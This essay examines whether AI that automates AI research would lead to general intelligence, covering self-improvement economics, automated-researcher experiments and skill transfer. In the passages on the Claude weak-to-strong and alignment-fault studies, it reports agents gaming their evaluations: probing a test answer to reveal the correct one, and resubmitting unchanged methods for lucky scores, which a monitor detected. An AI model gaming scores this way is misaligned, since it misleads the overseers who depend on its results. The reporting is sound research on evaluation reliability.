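Naam argued the opposite that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates on the tasks its researchers gave them generally rose between January and July. Both could be right if they describe different sets of tasks.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

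Even a modest gain could grow quickly if each improvement in AI produced a larger one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate whether this is already happening. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. Companies keep adding both, so nobody can observe this directly, and the estimate has to come from a model.

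The model describes a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Economists measure the strength of such links with elasticities. If a 1% rise in one quantity causes a 2% rise in another, the elasticity is 2. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms)

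If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant exponential rate, and below 1 it fizzles out.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, the same rate that Genewein and colleagues use. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the return to research at ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

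To estimate how much better algorithms improve capability, they assume that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power, then compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. This gives a value of about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

Nobody has measured the remaining link, from capability to research effort, but given the other two values, it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

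Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the real figure might be by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. At that time, evidence that AI sped up engineering at all was inconclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point added about 9%, compounded. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold rise. They conclude that AI progress is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration.

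They call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If Redwood's figure of 1.55 is used instead, each point added only about 3%. Labour is also only one input to research, so a given rise in people's productivity raises total research effort by less. The survey was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the two parts of the estimate cover different models.

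The 15% threshold is no more certain. It depends on the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. A real fourfold gain in research effort would then exceed the threshold, although Redwood's guess still wouldn't. But research effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but progress is the same, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

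The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of those 16 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last 4 points would have added about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They cite this same calculation, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

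### Is the contribution material yet?

The first-step view requires only that AI help enough to bring AGI much closer, not that the acceleration sustain itself. At the present rate, AI probably doesn't help that much. Suppose AGI is five years away and AI makes progress 1.18 times as fast throughout, in line with Redwood's guess. Without AI's help, AGI would be 5.9 years away, so AI would save about 11 months, which is a real contribution but hardly a main cause. If the survey's fourfold figure were accurate, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast and AI would save nearly four years, which would make the second claim of the first-step view look much stronger. The evidence for the lower figure is better, though it rests largely on informed guesses, and no company has published a measurement that would settle the matter.

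Today's rate is unlikely to last five years, however, given how quickly Claude's share of the work rose in 2026. Anthropic argues that the gains will compound even if AI never becomes good at choosing research directions, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. People would focus on choosing directions, and each could oversee much more work. That is plausible, but Amdahl's law applies here too. As AI takes over the other tasks, the pace will increasingly depend on how quickly people can choose which experiments to run and decide which results to believe.

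## Can a system automate AI research before it is generally intelligent?

If choosing experiments and judging their results require general intelligence, nobody can fully automate AI research until AGI exists. But if a system can learn to do both while it still fails at ordinary mental work, full automation could come first. Partial automation could be enough to support the first-step view, which holds that AI that helps build AI comes before general intelligence.

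### Reasons to expect early automation

Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because the work is mostly digital. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, but an AI researcher's experiment is a program that another program can start, monitor and stop. Much of the work also has a clear measure of success, such as how fast code runs or what share of test questions a model answers correctly. A system can therefore try many ideas and keep the ones that score well, and its developers can reward good scores when they train it.

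AI companies also have unusually strong reasons to try automating AI research. Success would give any of them a major advantage over its rivals, and they have better data on their own work than anyone else, such as the full history of their code. Few rules require a human to do the research. The first systems that can replace a remote worker may be expensive to run, so companies would probably use them first in highly paid jobs such as AI research.

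Research also tolerates mistakes better than many jobs do. A surgeon who is usually brilliant but sometimes careless is dangerous, whereas a research group can discard nine bad ideas and build on the tenth, as long as it can tell which one is good.

AI research is less demanding when experiments are digital, results have clear scores and mistakes are tolerable, so the argument for early automation depends mostly on how much of the research has these features. Companies will direct their efforts to where there is money and data, and data also helps them train better systems, but neither makes the research itself less demanding.

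### Epoch's case for broad automation

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* rejects the expectation that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". Epoch AI attributes only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988 to spending on research and development, and about half to investment in capital such as machinery. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research.

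Even if that is true, it doesn't settle which jobs AI automates first. Epoch AI points out that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which weakens their incentive to automate it. But an AI company that speeds up its own research can sell better models before its rivals do. Governments may also favour AI research, chip design and military technology over more valuable civilian uses, because those fields add more to national power.

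Epoch AI expects AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it takes over research entirely, because of the skills research requires. It reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need just language, logic and mathematics. Of the five most important tasks, only one met that description. It then had GPT-4.5, a language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way. Epoch AI concluded that fully automating research probably requires systems that can operate ordinary computer software, coordinate with human teams, complete complex projects over long periods and handle physical equipment. A system with all those skills could already do many routine jobs.

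This supports the bridge view's claim about order, but less strongly for AI research than the medical example suggests. The most important task on the list is following safety procedures with toxic materials, which AI researchers rarely have to do. Without the physical work, the main obstacles left are computer use, teamwork and long projects. Epoch AI is also asking when AI will do all of the research, but people working with AI could speed up AI development long before then.

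### Research with an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has contributed to AI development without being able to run a research project. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores each new version. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the best-scoring correct programs go into a pool from which the next changes start. The selection rules keep some variety in the pool so that the search doesn't narrow to minor variations on one program.

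Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program for one heavily used calculation, in the training of its Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule tasks in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These gains are modest, but experts would otherwise have had to find them. People still had to write the instructions and evaluators that AlphaEvolve used.

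Anthropic gave its Claude models more freedom. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

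A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours Claude, because the two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents cheated by changing the answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found.

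Claude's ideas also varied in how well they carried over to new problems. The best one worked on mathematics and coding data as well, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea badly and that it could still work.

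*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults in language models' behaviour. One was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a true answer because the user believes something else. This is safety research, but the steps are much the same as in capability research, since the agents have to find a training method, prepare data, train a model and measure the result.

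For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed methods. Each attempt involved training a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean, so a method that did not improve the model on one benchmark scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Claude's best method beat the best human method on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas.

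But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of Claude's lead also depends on whether average or best results are compared. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether the agents needed people to give them a starting idea. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which Claude chose its own starting point. In the April study, by contrast, agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. The newer agents used a stronger model and began with a review of published work, and either change might explain why they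 needed less guidance.

The agents still depended on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of Claude's proposals used one published technique. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can help train a stronger one, which recursive self-improvement would require. But the test covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same automated audit that produced its final score.

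Amazon researchers tried automated training on a larger scale in *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), using a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the training recipe, ran it and reported the results, and another agent used their reports to plan the next round. The final model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition and ranked 8th out of roughly 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. People had built and checked the initial training setup, which already scored 0.80.

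Shi and colleagues put more weight on a change of strategy than on the final score. The agents had been optimizing an internal test score. In the third round that score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In the fourth round the system stopped optimizing the internal score, which fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

Recognizing that a measure has stopped being useful is an important part of research judgement, but here the system was applying a rule that people had written. Its fixed instructions were to rank the leaderboard above the internal score and to pay attention to the gap between them. The benefit was a gain of 0.01 in a single campaign that was not repeated.

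### Research without an automatic score

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a complete research project. Their system, the AI Scientist, proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, runs experiments, then writes and reviews the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

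One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned, because AI had written it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the paper as a study of a technique for making a neural network's internal representations more consistent over time. *Nature* published a later account in March 2026.

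This test was easier than it may sound. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and was looking for interesting negative results, like the one the paper reported. Yamada and colleagues also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit them. They concluded that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The AI Scientist could go through every stage of a research project but couldn't reliably do good research.

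Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents a harder test, based on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

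For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions and written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference. The original findings were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look them up.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments, used websites and collected reviews by email. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The result weakens Epoch AI's argument, because Epoch expected computer use to be one of the skills that would delay automation. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

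The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents then gave up the ambitious ones after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

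Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the same problems appeared. That agent did find real-world data, but it also managed its budget badly, spending all of it in just over two days.

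Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The study also has no human baseline. A good researcher who had to produce a paper in six days might have written a poor one too, though they probably wouldn't have left half the budget unused, as the AI did.

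Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, which may do better. But even the engineering isn't fully automated yet. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Why an automatic score makes such a difference

Agents did well when a program could check each attempt, but badly when someone had to judge whether the work answered the question. When scoring is automatic, an agent can make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. If only 3% of its ideas are good, 150 attempts will produce four or five good ones on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. If a reliable test can identify the good ideas, the bad ones waste only time and computing power. Little of either was needed in the August study, where an attempt took half an hour of training and the agents' use of Claude cost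 about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers.

An unreliable test changes the result. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer that was about as accurate overall as human reviewers. But on conference papers from 2025, it recommended accepting 83% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If the reviewer judged the 150 ideas with the same error rates, it would approve about 4 good ones and 76 bad ones, and further attempts would not improve that ratio.

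A score also helps an agent decide what to do next. Without one, the agents in the Kirgis study had to judge whether a weak result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment, and whether a paper was good enough to submit. Their own automated reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds of revision. If AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it, developers could use those judgements to train AI systems to do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may have been rejecting everything.

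People can also turn an open question into one whose answers can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research, the work of making AI behave as people intend, to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Once a person has designed a good evaluation, many agents could use it to test their ideas.

However, the evaluations have to remain reliable when those agents try to raise their scores. In the August study, an automated monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In Amazon's experiment, the internal score became misleading even without cheating. As agents get better at raising scores, people may have to work harder to keep the scores meaningful.

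The cost of experiments also limits automated research. Shi and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an experiment costs a thousand times more at 30 billion parameters than with the small models common in this research. An agent limited to five attempts instead of 150 can't search widely, so it has to choose well, even if the scoring is perfect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect a similar problem with faults that appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

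It is unclear how much of AI development is work that a program can score. In AI as Normal Technology's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the Kirgis team expect fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that this will become explosive. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most gains come from measurable work, systems well short of AGI could already contribute a great deal, as the first-step view requires, but full automation would still need a system that can decide what is worth measuring.

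### Is research taste a separate skill?

That decision is a matter of research taste. If taste is a separate skill, companies could train it into a system that lacks general ability.

Wen and colleagues question whether AI needs taste. They suggest that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, trying a diverse set of directions might work instead. An elegant idea can easily turn out worse than a simple one. The argument is reasonable when experiments take few resources and a program can score them, but diversity can't replace judgement when an agent can make only a few attempts.

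One part of taste, predicting which ideas will work, does look separable. Every finished experiment has a known result, so developers can train a system to predict results and check its accuracy. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI already predicts more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training AI forecasters to choose which expensive experiments to run. Automated research would also supply more training data, because agents record their failures, while human researchers seldom publish theirs.

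Originality may also be partly separable. In the August study, two additional agents had to keep proposing methods until another model rated one as novel enough. On sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The novel method did worse than the ordinary one in a separate safety audit, but on another fault the novel method did much better. Making the agents more original was easy, but it didn't reliably produce better methods.

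The failures in the Kirgis study look more general. The agents could propose promising hypotheses, but they couldn't keep to a plan for several days or recognize when criticism meant they should start over. A lawyer preparing a long case needs to do both. When Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' software based on earlier failures, it made sweeping changes in response to a single example. The researchers connect the agents' mistakes to language models' wider tendency to accept a question's premise when they should challenge it.

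If a single weakness causes all of this, research judgement will probably improve along with judgement in other work. But the team disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had become locked into their first conclusions.

Shi and colleagues found another reason to think that research requires breadth. They first assigned data, training and evaluation to separate specialized agents, as a human team might. This failed, and they got better results from identical agents that each handled a whole experiment. In their view, the ability to reason across all parts of the problem was scarce, and dividing the work wasted it. All the systems in these experiments also ran on broadly trained language models, and nobody tested a system that knew only AI research.

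Even the full range of skills used in AI research is much narrower than general intelligence. Planning a long project is useful in many jobs, but a system could learn it from research projects first, since AI companies have many records of them. A system might therefore learn to run a research laboratory before it counted as AGI. The opposite order is also possible, and the experiments so far are compatible with both.

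## Would automated AI research lead to general intelligence?

Suppose an AI company automates all the research it does today, from fixing training code to choosing the next experiment. The first-step view depends on that research leading to AGI, and it might not. The company could keep getting better at building the kind of system it already builds, but that kind of system might never become generally intelligent.

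### The case that AGI would follow

The argument that automated research leads to AGI has three premises:

1. AI systems can take over AI research as companies now do it.
2. Either present methods will produce AGI once someone refines them enough, or automated researchers will find the methods that are missing.
3. Neither computing power nor data runs out first.

Chan and colleagues allow for both options in the second premise. They count more efficient training, better synthetic data and new paradigms among the software advances AI could contribute. A paradigm here is a basic approach to building AI, such as training a large language model on text. But a system that makes training more efficient may not be able to invent a new paradigm.

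*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, describes a huge part of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking that the results make sense. Clark thinks AI's coding ability and general world knowledge already speed up scientists and automate some of this work. The experiments on automated research support his claim about running experiments, but give much less support for AI choosing a direction.

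Defenders of present methods also point out that experts have repeatedly named something language models could never do, and a year or two later the models did it. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about limits, but it doesn't show that there are none. When search engines arrived, a computer could display an excellent poem after a few keystrokes. Anyone who looked only at the output, and didn't know the computer was retrieving the poem, might have concluded that computers would soon write good poetry.

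Automation could also speed up progress without changing its character. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares this possibility to a car that used to go 200 miles an hour and now goes 300. He compares his other scenario, in which the character of progress does change, to a car that can now fly.

Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, 800 looking for gains within the current paradigm and 200 looking for new ones. He cites Dario Amodei's estimate that a company's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. If AI greatly expanded the work of the 800, algorithms might become 40 times as efficient each year, though Ball thinks this unlikely. He also considers yearly factors of 8 and 4.8.

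Because these factors compound, the gains are smaller than they look. A laboratory that improves eightfold a year reaches any given level of efficiency only 1.5 times as fast as one that improves fourfold (ln 8/ln 4). Even a fortyfold yearly improvement makes it only about 2.7 times as fast. If refining present methods at the fourfold rate would lead to AGI in six years, the eightfold rate would get there in four, as long as efficiency is all that's missing. If present methods can't lead to AGI, the outcome depends on the 200, and speeding up the 800 won't help.

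### Could the current approach run out first?

Some people expect AI to automate current research and still fall short of AGI. They reason as follows:

1. Current research mostly consists of trying variations on known techniques, building training environments and doing mathematics of moderate depth.
2. All of this work has measurable results, so AI systems can learn to do it through training on automatic scores and through searches like AlphaEvolve's.
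3. The current approach can't produce AGI, however much anyone refines it.

Automated researchers would then get to the end of the current approach quickly and find no AGI there.

The second premise is more optimistic than the experiments on automated research justify, because people still chose what to score in them. The third premise is more controversial. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

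According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, as language models do. Gary Marcus expects the first AGIs to combine insights from deep learning with something else. If LeCun is right, much of what automated researchers learn about training neural networks could still be useful after language models reach their limit.

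Alexander grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he denies that this puts AGI far in the future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so by this rule an equally important idea should come in about nine more years.

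In a common form of the rule, if the last such idea came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*), which reaches 25% when *t* = *a*/3. That wait is three years for an idea as important as the transformer, and a little over five for one as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He thinks the real waits will be shorter because the field has many more researchers than it used to.

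These numbers are weak evidence, since each comes from a single past interval. They also give the chance that some major idea will appear, which may not be the one AGI needs. Alexander's point about computing power is stronger. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale the technology up. They have now built far more computing capacity, so they could turn a new idea into a large model much sooner.

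However, Alexander's argument applies equally if people find the new paradigm, so it makes early AGI more plausible without showing that research done by AI would cause it.

Those who expect the current approach to reach a limit before AGI also accept that its last systems might be research tools powerful enough for people to invent AGI with them. LeCun would then be right that language models don't become AGI, and the first-step view would also be right, because AI short of AGI would have been a main cause of AGI.

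### Does AGI need ideas that only AGI could find?

A different objection is that the plan is circular:

1. AGI requires concepts that nobody has yet.
2. AI systems in the near future will be able to optimize code and do other well-specified research, but not invent such concepts.
3. So the research that leads to AGI is the part that these systems can't do.

The objection is to forecasts of early AGI that are based on success on research-engineering benchmarks. Halving a program's running time doesn't show that a system could have invented the transformer. Those who raise the objection accept that reasonable people disagree about the first premise, but they complain that these forecasts rest on the unstated assumption that it is false.

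Even if all of this is true, people could find the concepts while AI builds and runs the tests. Suppose people alone would need 20 years to find the missing concept, with 8 years of thinking and 12 years of building and running tests. If AI makes the building and testing five times as fast, the total falls to 8 + 12/5 = 10.4 years. AI would have brought AGI forward by almost ten years without contributing any new concepts. Ball expects something similar when a brilliant researcher can hand the testing of an idea to many automated junior researchers.

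The example assumes that labour takes up the 12 years. If researchers spend most of that time waiting for computing power, faster engineers won't help much. AI companies have enormous budgets, so if a shortage of competent engineers were holding back new ideas, they could presumably have hired more. Researchers also seem to have no trouble finding uses for all the computing power they get. Ball adds that deciding who gets computing power involves office politics and disagreements about strategy, which look much harder to automate than coding.

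A more optimistic reply is that many of the missing concepts may already have been published. Computer science and neuroscience are full of half-explored ideas, some of which nobody has tried on modern hardware. Automated researchers could test and combine thousands of them, so even a low success rate would be enough. Testing so many would also take a lot of computing power, unless the researchers could tell in advance which ideas were worth testing.

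*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training one model to propose ways of improving others. Testing each proposal would have required a training run, so the researchers had a language model predict the improvement using records from earlier experiments. The proposer's reward depended on this prediction, so judging a proposal took one request to a language model. The researchers capped extreme predictions because a few wild guesses could otherwise have dominated the training.

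*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes another substitute for experiments. No program can check whether a research idea is good, so the researchers used citations as evidence of which work other scientists preferred and trained a model on those preferences.

Both methods could help AI choose among ideas that resemble earlier ones, but they are probably least reliable for the novel ideas that matter most to this objection. A predictor has little relevant data when a proposal differs from every recorded experiment, and scientists may take years to start citing work that founds a new paradigm.

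The objection also depends on a sharp line between refining old concepts and inventing new ones, and that line may not exist. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the transformer, but it also includes the 2024 advance that let language models reason at length before answering. That advance built on language models without replacing them. If novelty comes in degrees, AI might progress from small inventions to large ones before it is generally intelligent.

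Automated AI research could lead to general intelligence, but a forecaster who relies on this should look for signs that AI is getting better at inventing new methods. Inventing AlphaGo's combination of self-play and tree search was different work from making the finished program faster, and AI could speed up one without the other.

### Could routine research be enough?

AI may not need to do inventive research before AGI at all. One argument for this separates routine research from frontier research. Routine research uses known methods to train new skills into the next model. Frontier research can require someone to develop and master new theories. The argument has three premises:

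1. What current AI systems mainly lack is the ability to learn deep new skills by themselves, so people have to train those skills in.
2. Training in a skill by known methods takes a mostly fixed set of abilities, which people can teach to AI.
3. Once AI does this work, each version can pass on more skills to the next, until the skills add up to general intelligence.

If these claims are true, automated routine research is a milestone on the way to AGI, and it may need no further breakthrough. Automated frontier research is a sign that AGI has arrived and has little effect on when it arrives, because an AI that can master new theories by itself is already AGI.

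This is a strong argument for the first-step view because it requires so little of AI before AGI. But its assumption that frontier research proves general intelligence goes too far under the median-person definition, because an AI might master new theories of machine learning and still fail at much ordinary work. Such an AI's frontier research could also help bring about AGI.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how companies already add skills to models one at a time. Reed cites Mechanize, which builds training environments (simulated tasks where a model can practise). One of its engineers spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single failure seen in a leading model. An AI system could learn to do this work, but Reed thinks it would soon run out of skills it knew how to teach.

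Reed's reason is that models need practice, and companies lack the data for practising most things. The internet holds a vast record of programmers' actual work, but for most other jobs it has mainly descriptions and advice. Reed notes that there is plenty of strategy advice online for the card game Dominion, and that Claude can write compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. Algorithms that learn more from each example would still need some examples to learn from.

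Reed also doubts that simulations can replace real-world experience. An isolated system would have to judge its progress by its own tests, which can be misleading. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, he reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In markets, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until someone offers a product and customers respond. So he expects AI to learn most skills through use in the real economy, which takes time.

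Reed argues against a rapid jump to superintelligence, and many of his examples are things few people can do, such as running a Fortune 500 company or designing better drones for Ukraine. Matching the median person requires much less. A lot of ordinary office work leaves digital records, and a program can check some of it. His objection is therefore weaker against AGI defined as matching the median person than against the stricter thresholds, which require expert performance in every desk job.

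The argument would also lose much of its force if skills carried over from one field to another. Automated researchers could then train a model on mathematics and code, where it can practise easily, and improve its performance in other fields without building an environment for every skill. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that this happens. For Chan and colleagues, the key question about data is whether skills carry over, because progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

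### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Several experiments have tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that earn a reward. In mathematics, a program can give the reward by checking the final answer against the correct one.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. To find out why, the team trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning.

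Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%. On four tests of other abilities, such as conversation and following instructions, it raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%. The two copies that learned by imitation got much worse on those tests, averaging 21.1% and 29.0%. So the training method made a large difference, even though the subject was the same.

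The average makes the gain from reinforcement look broader than it is. Huan and colleagues measured transfer as the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, and found 29% for these four tests. Almost nine-tenths of that came from one test of answering questions in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the figure would be about 5%. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

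*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but produced only limited gains outside mathematics. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with logic puzzles but often made models worse at coding. Training on code improved most other skills in a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

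These experiments don't show whether the limit comes from the problems a model practises on or from how training rewards its answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time. Some versions got their rewards from a verifier that checked final answers, and others from a reward model, an AI system that had learned from human preferences to score whole responses. The last two columns of the table show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model.

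| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, with verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, with reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved responses to open-ended requests, which counts against the strongest version of Reed's claim, but the gains were much smaller than those from the reward model. More training of the same kind didn't help. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two open-ended tests. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model twice the size. A second AI judge gave lower scores but still scored the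 chat-trained model higher than the others.

Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though it involved no checking of mathematical answers. As Yin and colleagues suggest, the reward model may have recognized good reasoning. It also seems likely that both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities the model already had from its earlier training on text. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether practice in one field can create a skill the model never had. Automated researchers would need that kind of transfer where Reed's missing data is the problem.

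Even the evidence for broad transfer comes from tasks with fairly clear answers. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to draw lessons from a failed or successful attempt and use them to guide the next one. Training on mathematics also improved this coaching in text games and instruction following. The paper concludes that the model learned a general ability that extends beyond verifiable tasks. But a program can check whether a player has won a game, and the instruction test was also scored on strict accuracy, so these results don't show that the coaching would help a manager or a biologist.

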